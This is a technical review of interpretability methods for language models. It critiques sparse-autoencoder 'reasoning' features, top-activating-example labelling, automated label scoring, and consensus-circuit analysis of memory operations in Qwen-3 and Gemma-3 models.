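The first experiment tests whether a few words are enough to activate a candidate feature. For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning traces. They inserted some of these tokens into web text, usually three in a 64-token passage, and compared the feature's activation on 500 passages with insertions and 500 without. They tried eight insertion methods, such as placing the tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting two- and three-token phrases, and classified each feature by its largest effect.

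The study covers 22 configurations. Fourteen are the main combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, six come from three further models, and two repeat the work with the other rankings. Pooling the 1,400 places in the top-100 lists of the main configurations gives these results:

| Effect of inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
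| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted tokens activate between 45% and 90% of candidates, depending on the configuration. Counting only large effects, the range is 23% to 66%. In two older models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the figure is between 1% and 8%, so the finding is much stronger for some models than for others.

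The test is also biased towards finding an effect. Taking the largest of eight results raises the score, and the baseline was unaltered text, so part of the change could come from inserting any out-of-place words. The test also shows only that words are sufficient to activate a feature. A feature that responds both to the word "wait" and to backtracking without it would count as word-driven, and Ma and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such mixed features.

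### Searching for counterexamples

The second experiment examined features that had barely responded to inserted tokens, up to 20 per configuration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro model received a feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that strongly activate it, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. It then wrote two kinds of test:

- **False positives:** text without reasoning that fits the hypothesis. These succeed if the feature's activation exceeds half its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
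- **False negatives:** paraphrases that keep the reasoning but change the wording. These succeed if activation stays below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini could revise its attempts for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three successes of each kind, and then gave a verdict on the feature. It classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations, or the 126 from the remaining ones, as genuine reasoning features.

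One feature was active on a passage about dividing four bananas between two friends and on bookshelf assembly instructions that used phrases such as "I first need to determine". It was not active on an impersonal version of the banana problem. Gemini concluded that the feature responds to first-person planning language.

The explanation that words drive this feature is convincing, but the overall score of zero is less conclusive than it looks. Working out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf is arguably reasoning. Some paraphrases also removed the deliberation along with the wording. One turned a passage about how to approach the ethics of AI into a plain statement of where the risks lie.

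The search is also adaptive, so a feature can fail because of a few unusual texts, and the result does not show how often it would fail on ordinary ones. It would help to run the same procedure on features already known to follow meaning across different wordings, to check that a feature can pass.

Ma and colleagues steered one model with its three highest-ranked features. Accuracy stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on a set of difficult science questions. They treat this as supplementary evidence, because steering can change a model's performance whether or not a feature represents reasoning.

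### Replies and related evidence

The criticism applies more directly to some of the earlier work than to the rest. Ma and colleagues tested the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, and found that inserted tokens activated 77% of candidates on maths traces and 59% on general ones. But they selected their own 100 candidates and did not test the 46 hand-checked features as a set. They did not test the directions found by Venhoff and colleagues at all.

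Some evidence suggests that such directions can represent more than words. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction taken from an ordinary model can make the corresponding reasoning model backtrack. Decoding the direction into tokens did not produce words associated with backtracking, so its effect does not come simply from making "wait" more likely.

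Cues and processes can also be hard to separate because they occur together. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that words such as "Wait" follow at least half of the answers that models propose partway through a trace, but only about 2% of final answers. A direction representing confidence can change the probability of these words. A feature for "Wait" may therefore be a useful sign that the model is reconsidering an answer, even if the feature does not carry out the reconsideration.

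In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to replying directly to the criticism of ordinary SAEs. They accept it and use SAEs that encode the average activity over a passage instead of the activity on each token. For five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking and planning, they chose one feature per SAE and tested it on original passages, on rewrites that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and on rewrites that kept the cue words but removed the reasoning.

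On backtracking passages without cue words, the best passage-level SAE detected 66%, while two token-level SAEs each detected less than 5%. The detection threshold allowed up to 5% of ordinary web documents to pass, so the token-level features did no better than they would on unrelated text.

However, this comparison favours the new design, because the rewrites removed or kept the words that had activated the token-level features, not those that might activate the passage-level ones. The result supports the claim that the token-level features depend on cue words, but it is weaker evidence that the passage-level features do not depend on them.

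### A worked example: an "arithmetic" feature

Suppose a feature is present on 94 of 100 sums such as "27 + 15 =" and on almost no news text, and a researcher labels it "arithmetic". Three more sets of 100 inputs can test the label: dates written in digits, sentences with number words but no calculation ("three friends waited"), and sums written out in words ("twenty-seven plus fifteen is"). The table shows invented results.

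| Sums in digits | Dates | Number words, no sum | Sums in words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 91 | 4 | 6 | Responds to digits |
| 94 | 89 | 87 | 92 | Responds to numbers in any form |
| 94 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Responds to sums in digits, or to symbols such as "+" |
| 94 | 41 | 5 | 90 | Responds more often to sums than to dates, but is not selective for sums |
| 94 | 3 | 2 | 88 | The arithmetic label survives |

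If the results fit the third pattern, the researcher should also test "+" and "=" where there is nothing to add, as in "C++". If they fit the last pattern, the feature may still be responding to the word "plus", because the sums written in words all contain it. To check, the researcher could add "two bedrooms plus a study" and "Ana had twenty-seven stamps and bought fifteen more". An arithmetic feature should be inactive on the first and active on the second. A closely related task, such as choosing the larger of two numbers, would show whether the feature responds to arithmetic or to any judgement about quantities. All of these tests provide evidence about a response claim, not a use claim.

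The number of inputs limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the feature appears on none of 100 dates, its true rate on dates could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 dates with no appearances.

### Selecting on one sample and testing on another

When a feature ranks first out of thousands, part of its score is probably due to luck. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of which distinguishes two collections of text. If the scores vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest Cohen's d will still be about 0.18 with 1,000 passages in each collection. With only 20 passages in each, it will be above 1.2, higher than the average for the top 100 "reasoning" features in any of the main configurations.

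The remedy is to use one sample to choose the feature and the rule for deciding when it is present, then measure selectivity on new inputs without changing either. Wang and colleagues used 400 passages per kind of reasoning to find features and another 100 to test them. They fixed the features and thresholds before writing the cue-word rewrites.

Galichin and colleagues only partly separated choosing features from testing them. They chose nine of the features for their final steering tests because they had improved accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems, then reported results on the same set. The reported gains on that set are probably too high, but the AIME results do not have this problem.

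A random split protects against selecting features by chance but not against surface cues, because both halves contain the same cues. In the six-language study, results on the validation and test problems correlated at 0.89, even though many of the shared features responded to punctuation. Holding back whole prompt templates, topics or sources is therefore better. When Ma and colleagues selected features separately on their two reasoning collections, the two top-100 lists for the same model and layer shared between 11 and 32 features.

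## What the strongest-activating inputs show and hide

Comparison inputs can test a label such as "arithmetic", but researchers first have to propose the label, and they usually base it on the feature's top-activating inputs. This is quick and often gives a sensible label. But the strongest activations are a small, unusual sample of the feature's activity, and they include no cases where the feature should have been active but wasn't.

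### How a feature gets its label

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Collect the ten or twenty passages with the highest activations and highlight the most active tokens.
3. Ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common, and use the answer as the label.

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each feature. On one page, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the label "various forms of the Arabic script". The examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, all from one collection of text. In those roughly 3.1 million tokens, a feature active on one token in a thousand would be active about 3,100 times. A list of its top twenty activations would cover about 0.6% of those activations.

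The inputs that activate a feature most strongly can differ from the other inputs that activate it. Suppose a feature is active on 100 prompts that call for a deletion, with activations around 8, and on 900 prompts that call for an update, with activations around 4. If activations within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the top twenty will almost certainly all be deletions. A researcher who looked only at those twenty would label the feature "deletion", even though 90% of the prompts that activate it call for an update.

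Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. They also zeroed each neuron in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top 10% for 31%.

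Each of those 15 images mattered about nine times as much as an average image, but they were too few to make up much of the total. The strongest activations of an SAE feature probably account for a larger share of its effect, because the feature is zero on most inputs.

### One neuron, several meanings

A top-activating list also depends on the text it is drawn from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

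To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, some contained those for a random direction in the network's activity, and some contained random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top-activating or random sentences.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
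|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across four collections of text, the inputs that activated each neuron most strongly showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that the network uses a direction to represent anything.

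One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest is that each collection covers a narrow range of language and occupies its own region of the network's activation space. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. The sentences that most strongly activate the same direction can therefore be quite different in each collection.

Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble one another even if the direction has no general meaning. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that are not there. The number of patterns they found per direction ranged on average from 0.56 for the most sceptical annotator to 1.6 for the least.

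Some directions have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held across all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance for four collections, but most trends in one collection did not carry over to the others.

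They recommend testing labels on several datasets. For a claim about a task, one of these should consist of the task's own prompts. A label based on web pages may not describe what the feature responds to in an AI agent's memory prompts, which have a different format and vocabulary.

Random directions are still a problem with SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which a component that is normally learned, such as the feature directions, is random. On an automated measure of interpretability, the random versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. A feature can therefore have a convincing label without being a real unit of the model's computation.

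### What happens at weaker activations

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have examined how well labels fit across the full range of activations. They measure precision, though they call it specificity.

The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found is a convenient test case because a computer can recognise Arabic script by its characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

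Even 25% is almost 200 times the base rate, so a weak activation is still some evidence of Arabic script. But the precision a researcher reports depends on the threshold, and a threshold of 5 excludes any Arabic text that activates the feature weakly.

More abstract concepts are harder to check automatically. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) therefore used one language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a label matched the text that activated a feature in another, Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper did this for four features, with about 1,000 activations of each. The strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to similar bridges, other tourist attractions and monuments.

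They suggest several possible reasons. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE might have separated the model's features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activations. These explanations affect a selectivity claim differently. For example, the claim should be broader if the feature responds to related ideas, whereas the researcher needs a new label if the current one is wrong.

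Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about weak activations because the strongest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. This is reasonable for any single input, but there can be many more weak activations than strong ones, and a task-specific feature should not have many small effects on other tasks. The four features are also atypical, since the researchers chose them for their straightforward interpretations.

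Sampling examples from the whole activation range is a better way to check a label. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. An annotator then scored how well the examples fitted a single interpretation, without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score above 8 meant the unit was quite interpretable.

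Sampling this way also produces better labels. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI compared labels a language model wrote from a feature's top examples with labels written from a sample of all its activations. The labels based on top examples were too narrow and were worse at predicting when the feature would be active.

### Clean labels and missed cases

Sampling inputs from every level of nonzero activation leaves out those on which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 200 of 1,000 deletion prompts and on nothing else. Every sampled example would support the label "deletion", but a monitor that relied on the feature would miss the other 800 deletion prompts.

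The Arabic-script feature has such gaps. It was inactive on several examples of "al-", Arabic for "the", where a second Arabic feature was active instead. Gaps can also come from feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

Measuring sensitivity requires new examples of whatever the feature is supposed to respond to. Templeton and colleagues found this difficult at scale because it is hard to generate such text without bias. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) presents a method that does not need a label. This matters because text written to fit a bad label might fail to activate a reliable feature.

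For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 activating examples. Ten were the strongest, and the other five were a random sample that favoured stronger activations. They cut each example to the activating token and the ten tokens on each side. GPT-4.1-mini then read the examples, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of these texts that activate it.

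Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. They sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Within that group, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Most features with good labels were therefore fairly reliable, but about one in sixteen failed to activate on at least half of the texts that resembled its own examples.

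Poor imitation by the language model explains few of the cases in which its texts failed to activate a feature. People compared new texts with the feature's activating examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

The individual scores are rough, however, because each depends on only ten texts. If the texts were independent, a feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but 0.2 or less only about 0.2% of the time. Chance is therefore a much less likely explanation for the lowest scores. Three of the eight features that scored zero may have done so because the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature.

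Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens and those that were often inactive on their own shortened examples. The remaining features are relatively common and can activate with little context. A feature involved in deciding whether to delete a stored memory may need to combine information from much more distant parts of the text, so these results are weak evidence of how sensitive it would be.

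Larger SAEs had less sensitive features on average. Sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The trend remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features activated. A researcher who moves to a larger SAE to find a more specific feature may therefore get one that misses more of the task.

A feature can respond much less reliably to text that fits its label than to text like its own examples. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as responding to web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature, because it responds to code in the programming language Dart. The examples were broadly about web development, but the label left out the language that activated the feature.

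### Scoring a label

One way to catch bad labels is to test how well they predict a feature's activations. A person or language model reads the label and some new passages, predicts which passages activate the feature, and is scored on accuracy. EleutherAI calls this method detection. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages (five from each tenth of the activation range) and 20 random passages that did not activate the feature.

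Random passages are a weak test of a feature's label. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" is too broad, but it can still score well because few random passages contain the word.

The table below shows how the choice of passages could change the scores. In this hypothetical example, half of the activating passages contain "don't stop" and half "can't stop", no random passage contains "stop", and the predictions follow the label exactly. Each score is the average of the share of activating passages correctly identified and the share of non-activating passages correctly ruled out.

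| Label | Score against random passages | Score against other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Testing on random passages does not distinguish the broad label from the correct one, and it makes the narrow label look worse than the broad one. Testing on other uses of "stop" exposes the problem, because most uses of the word do not activate the feature. The feature therefore has low sensitivity for "stop", despite its perfect precision.

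In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select non-activating sentences that closely resemble activating ones and find that the selected sentences are more effective at refuting labels.

Templeton and colleagues did something similar by hand with a feature that was active on a misspelt variable name in Python code. The feature was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not on misspellings in English prose, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general typo feature. It was also active when code tried to divide by zero, which involves no misspelling. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though not necessarily all of them.

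Even an accurate label may not identify a single feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features across two models. Many of the features concern grammar, so a random sample may have less overlap. But a researcher who finds one feature labelled "deletion" should not assume it is the only one.

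McCann proposes scoring labels on whether they distinguish a feature from others that are often active on the same texts:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big]$$

Here $g$ runs over the $k$ features whose activating texts overlap most with those of feature $f$. The text $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. A language model uses only the label to estimate $J(t)$, the probability that $f$ is active on text $t$. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. The paper proposes this score but does not test it.

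### How automated labelling works now

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, so language models now write most labels. Many recent systems run their own tests rather than relying on a single reading of the top examples. In *SAGE* (2025), for example, a language model proposes several hypotheses about a feature and checks whether each has been tested adequately before drawing a conclusion.

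Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use a similar loop. For each proposed label, an AI agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures, and revises it. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels added that the text was in informal French, which was what the feature mainly responded to.

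A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. But each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones, and with four, a random order would put a revised label first 80% of the time. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that revision helps, and individual cases such as the French feature are more convincing.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a single round of labelling but addresses several of the problems with top examples. Two language models write labels from up to ten of a feature's strongest activations and five from each quarter of its activation range. Each model then tests the other's labels on passages from separate articles. Some of these passages don't activate the feature, including random ones and a harder set that activates a similar feature.

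Some features have a clear role that their activating inputs do not reveal. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on punctuation and common words such as prepositions, with no obvious theme, but that makes the model more likely to output "she" and "her". The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore also changes a feature's activation in contexts where the feature is active and observes how the output changes. It uses both the activating inputs and these output changes to revise its account of the feature.

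Automated systems can still share blind spots when language models both write and score the labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this in *DECODE* by having three language models write labels independently, scoring each label on three measures, and directing human experts to the features most worth checking. They also look for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two that each respond to a different random-looking set of mathematical terms. Each feature in such a pair can have a clean label and convincing examples, so the arbitrary split becomes visible only when someone compares the two sets of examples.

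## Recording which features appear in which task's circuit

To find out which tasks a model uses a feature for, researchers trace circuits for several tasks and record which features appear in each. They use a table with a row for every feature and a column for every task. A good label doesn't provide this information, because it predicts only which inputs activate the feature.

### Building the table

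The procedure has five steps:

1. Trace an attribution graph for each of many prompts from each task, with the same settings throughout.
2. Prune each graph to its most influential nodes.
3. List the features that remain in each graph, counting a feature once even if it appears at several tokens.
4. Calculate each feature's presence rate for each task, which is the fraction of the task's graphs that contain it. Features whose rate reaches a chosen threshold form the task's consensus circuit.
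5. Enter the presence rates in the table for every task, including the tasks whose consensus circuits lack the feature.

The first step requires choosing what the graph should explain. Mao and colleagues traced their graphs with the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). By default, the library explains the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten or once they account for 95% of the probability, whichever comes first. It can also explain the difference between two tokens' scores.

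These options can give different feature lists. A graph for the token DELETE may include features that make all four memory actions more likely. In a graph for the difference between DELETE and UPDATE, any feature that raises both scores equally cancels out. Hanna and Ameisen suspected a similar effect in their study of "a" and "an", where much of the influence probably passed through features that make either article more likely. The difference is therefore the better target for a claim about deletion in particular.

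Which features appear in a circuit also depends on how the graph is pruned. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graph under nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. For two small language models, the sets of edges kept under any two combinations had an average Jaccard index of about 0.34. Parekh deliberately included some combinations that kept few nodes but many edges and others that did the opposite, so ordinary variation in settings would probably matter less. Even so, two researchers could report quite different circuits from the same graph.

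Parekh's remedy is to score each edge by the share of settings under which it survives. Edges that survive every setting form the core, those that survive at least half are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. No setting can simply be a stricter version of another, because the core would then be whatever the strictest setting keeps. The same scoring would work for features, but it measures robustness on only one prompt, so a feature can survive every setting on one deletion prompt and be missing from the next prompt's circuit.

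### Setting a consensus threshold

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give a formula for the consensus circuit:

$$S_P=\Big\{c:\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c\in C_i]\;\ge P\Big\}$$

Here $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $\mathbf{1}[c\in C_i]$ is 1 if part $c$ belongs to that circuit and 0 if not. The average is therefore the part's presence rate, and $P$ is the threshold. They also measure how much of a typical prompt's circuit the consensus covers:

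$$\text{Reuse@}P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose each prompt's circuit has 20 features and on average 5 of them belong to the consensus circuit. Reuse is then 25%, and the consensus circuit leaves out three quarters of the features the model appears to use on a typical prompt.

Li and Subramani traced 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five models, using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts. One attribution method gave a median reuse of 88.6% at a threshold of 50%. Mean reuse was 60.8% at a threshold of 85% and 38.5% at 100%. With single neurons as the parts, median reuse was 3.9% at a threshold of 50% and almost zero at 85%. A strict threshold can therefore leave a task with an almost empty circuit, which will share nothing with any other task's circuit.

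Counting also ignores how much a feature contributes once it is present. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) instead adds up a feature's scores over all tokens in each prompt, divides by the prompt's median score, and combines the results with a power mean:

$$M_i=\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\Phi_i(p)$ is feature $i$'s score on prompt $p$, and $m$ is the number of prompts. Setting $\rho$ to ½ favors features that recur across prompts, while 2 favors features with a high peak. For example, suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four prompts, and another scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the others. Their combined scores are 1 and 0.25 with $\rho=½$, but 1 and 2 with $\rho=2$, which reverses their order. *Circuit-Diff* applies this scoring to different phrasings of a single fact, where recurrence is a good sign that a feature concerns the fact and not the phrasing.

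### Why rates say more than yes or no

In the invented table below, each task has 200 graphs and the consensus threshold is 50%.

| Feature | Delete | Update | Translate | Consensus circuits that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Delete |
| B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | Delete |
| C | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.03 | Delete |
| D | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 | None |

The rates support calling only feature A specific to deletion, although the last column alone would suggest that B and C are too. Feature B appears in about half of the graphs for every task, and its counts for Delete and Update differ by just eight graphs, so another sample of prompts could easily put it in the Update circuit instead. Feature C appears in almost half of the Update graphs and may help to resolve conflicts between memories.

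Feature D is missing from every consensus circuit, yet it is as good a sign of deletion as feature A. For each feature, about 94% of the graphs that contain it are deletion graphs. D is less sensitive than A, appearing in fewer than half of the deletion graphs. A feature's sensitivity is its rate on its own task, and its rates on the other tasks are its false positive rates.

A middling rate can also hide a pattern within the task. Feature D might appear in every deletion prompt where the user has sold something and in no others. To find such patterns, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) records each prompt's circuit as a string of ones and zeros and groups similar strings into families. The record for each prompt is therefore worth keeping along with the averages.

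The choice of columns matters as much as the rates. Hanna and Ameisen found that the "planning" features in their circuits appear to represent the planned word, such as "accountant", whether or not the model is planning. If every column were a planning task, such a feature would look specific to planning. A column for prompts that mention accountants without planning would show whether it is.

### Three memory operations compared

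Mao and colleagues compared three operations, Write, Manage and Read, within the same models, then repeated the work with a second memory system. Their prompts come from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Each prompt ends partway through a structured answer, so the next token begins an extracted fact for Write, the name of an action for Manage, or an answer for Read.

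Of the 200 graphs per operation, 140 were used to find features and 60 to test them. The average Write graph from the 8-billion-parameter (8B) Qwen-3 model had about 2,100 features left after pruning. The recurrence count used to make the top-30 lists includes only the 20 highest-ranked features in each graph, or about 1% of that total.

For the 8B model, the lists overlap as follows:

| Operations | Features shared out of 30 | Jaccard index | 95% interval |
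|---|---|---|---|
| Write and Read | 6 | 0.111 | 0.089–0.132 |
| Read and Manage | 5 | 0.091 | 0.071–0.111 |
| Write and Manage | 3 | 0.053 | 0.036–0.071 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the circuits form two groups, one for content (Write and Read) and one for routing (Manage). At this size, the evidence for this is modest, because Read shares almost as many features with Manage as with Write. The contrast is clearer in the 14B model, where Write shares five features with Read and none with Manage.

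Ablation provides a second kind of evidence for the division. The table shows the causal effect of each operation's top ten features relative to random features.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
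| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest model of each family, only Manage has a clear effect. Mao and colleagues infer that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them. They suggest that choosing among four actions is easier than producing open-ended text. The pattern appears in two model families, so it is unlikely to be specific to Qwen-3, though each figure covers only the operation's own prompts.

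The size of the overlap also depends on the transcoder. Switching Gemma-3 4B to a transcoder with more active features, without changing the model or the prompts, lowered the Jaccard index for Write and Read from 0.277 to 0.15, or from 13 shared features to about eight. The three causal effects also shrank, but the shared features were still concentrated in the same layer.

### A feature that is absent under one system and first under another

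The most informative row in the study belongs to feature 145,627 in layer 34 of the 8B model, or L34 F145627. Mao and colleagues describe it as part of a "hub" of about ten late-layer features that Write and Read share. Its rank depends on the memory system:

| Memory system | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| mem0 | 2nd | Not in the top 30 | In the top 30 |
| A-MEM | 4th | 1st | 3rd |

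With only the mem0 results, a researcher could reasonably describe the feature as specific to handling content. A-MEM, another memory system, stores each memory as a note with keywords and a summary of its context, and links related notes. Its equivalent of Manage decides whether a new note should change the existing network, which links to strengthen, and how to rewrite the context of neighbouring notes. It doesn't choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE.

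Mao and colleagues argue that this rewriting explains the change. A-MEM's Manage has to extract information from the new note, while mem0's only has to pick an action, so the feature appears wherever an operation extracts content. This account is consistent with the feature's presence in all the other operations, which extract or reproduce content. It is also consistent with A-MEM's Manage sharing six of its top thirty features with A-MEM's Write and Read.

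The position of the traced token is a problem for this explanation. The A-MEM prompt for Manage stops just after the field name "should_evolve", so the traced token answers a yes-or-no question. The model rewrites the context of neighbouring notes only later in its output. Planning for the rewrite may influence the traced token, but the graph doesn't show how the model produces the rewritten text.

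A-MEM's prompts contain longer, more structured notes, and the feature might respond to that structure instead. It might also help the model produce a value after a field name, which might matter less in mem0 because its list of permitted actions is short. Or it might be active in mem0's Manage graphs but rank below the top thirty, so its absence from the list doesn't show that it is absent from the graphs. Mao and colleagues report that it appears in 45 of the 60 Write graphs held back for testing, but they give no rates for Manage or Read.

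Removing the rewriting instruction from the A-MEM prompts would separate some of these explanations. The feature's presence rate should fall if the feature follows extraction, and stay about the same if it responds to structured notes. The reverse test would add an instruction to mem0's Manage prompt to rewrite the stored memory, without changing the format of the memories.

The second system also shows how much a task's list depends on how researchers set up the task. In the 8B model, the two systems' Manage lists share only three of 30 features, the same number that mem0's Manage and Write lists share. The Write lists share five and the Read lists 13. Part of the difference arises because the two versions of Manage do different things. But a claim that a feature is specific to "managing memory" should hold in both systems, and few features on these lists could meet this test.

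Smaller changes alter the top-30 lists less. When Mao and colleagues had mem0 retrieve three or ten memories instead of five, the lists for the affected operation had a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.71 with the originals. With one memory, the index for Read fell to 0.46, meaning the two lists shared 19 features.

### Does the hub need a memory?

If L34 F145627 follows content, it may not be specific to memory. Mao and colleagues describe the hub as a general mechanism for basing answers on supplied text, and say that memory systems "recruit" it. The hub must have existed before mem0 was added, because mem0 prompts the model and doesn't retrain it. It is still unclear whether the model uses the hub differently when the text comes from a memory.

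They tested this with a direct-context control. One set of prompts presented facts under the heading "MEMORY", and the other presented the same facts as an ordinary passage before the same question. For each set, they measured how the activity of ten hub features changed when the prompt contained a fact:

$$\mathbf{d}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{z}_{\text{support}}+\mathbf{z}_{\text{conflict}}\big)-\mathbf{z}_{\text{null}}$$

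The three vectors hold the hub's activations when the supplied fact is correct, when it is wrong, and when there is no fact. The directions computed for memories and for ordinary passages had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Directions computed from two random halves of the memory prompts had a similarity of 0.94. The hub therefore responds to memories and ordinary passages in similar but measurably different ways. The two kinds of prompt also had different headings and instructions, which could explain the difference.

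They then added each direction to the hub's activity when the supplied fact contradicted the model's own answer. They measured the change in a margin, defined as the log probability of the supplied answer minus that of the model's own answer.

| Direction added | Memory prompts | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| From memory prompts | −2.30 | +1.02 |
| From ordinary passages | −0.02 | +0.32 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only the memory direction controls how much the model relies on supplied text, and only when that text appears as a memory. This is hard to accept because adding the direction for "a memory is present" should make the model rely on the memory more, but the margin fell by 2.30. The paper calls this dampening, so the researchers may have subtracted the direction. But in an earlier test on the same model, subtracting a direction defined in the same way lowered the margin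 by only 0.53, and adding it raised the margin by 0.10.

The control is good evidence that the hub is not specific to memory, but weak evidence that the hub contains a memory-specific direction. A more direct test of feature L34 F145627 would be to trace graphs for the ordinary passages and report how often it appears in them.

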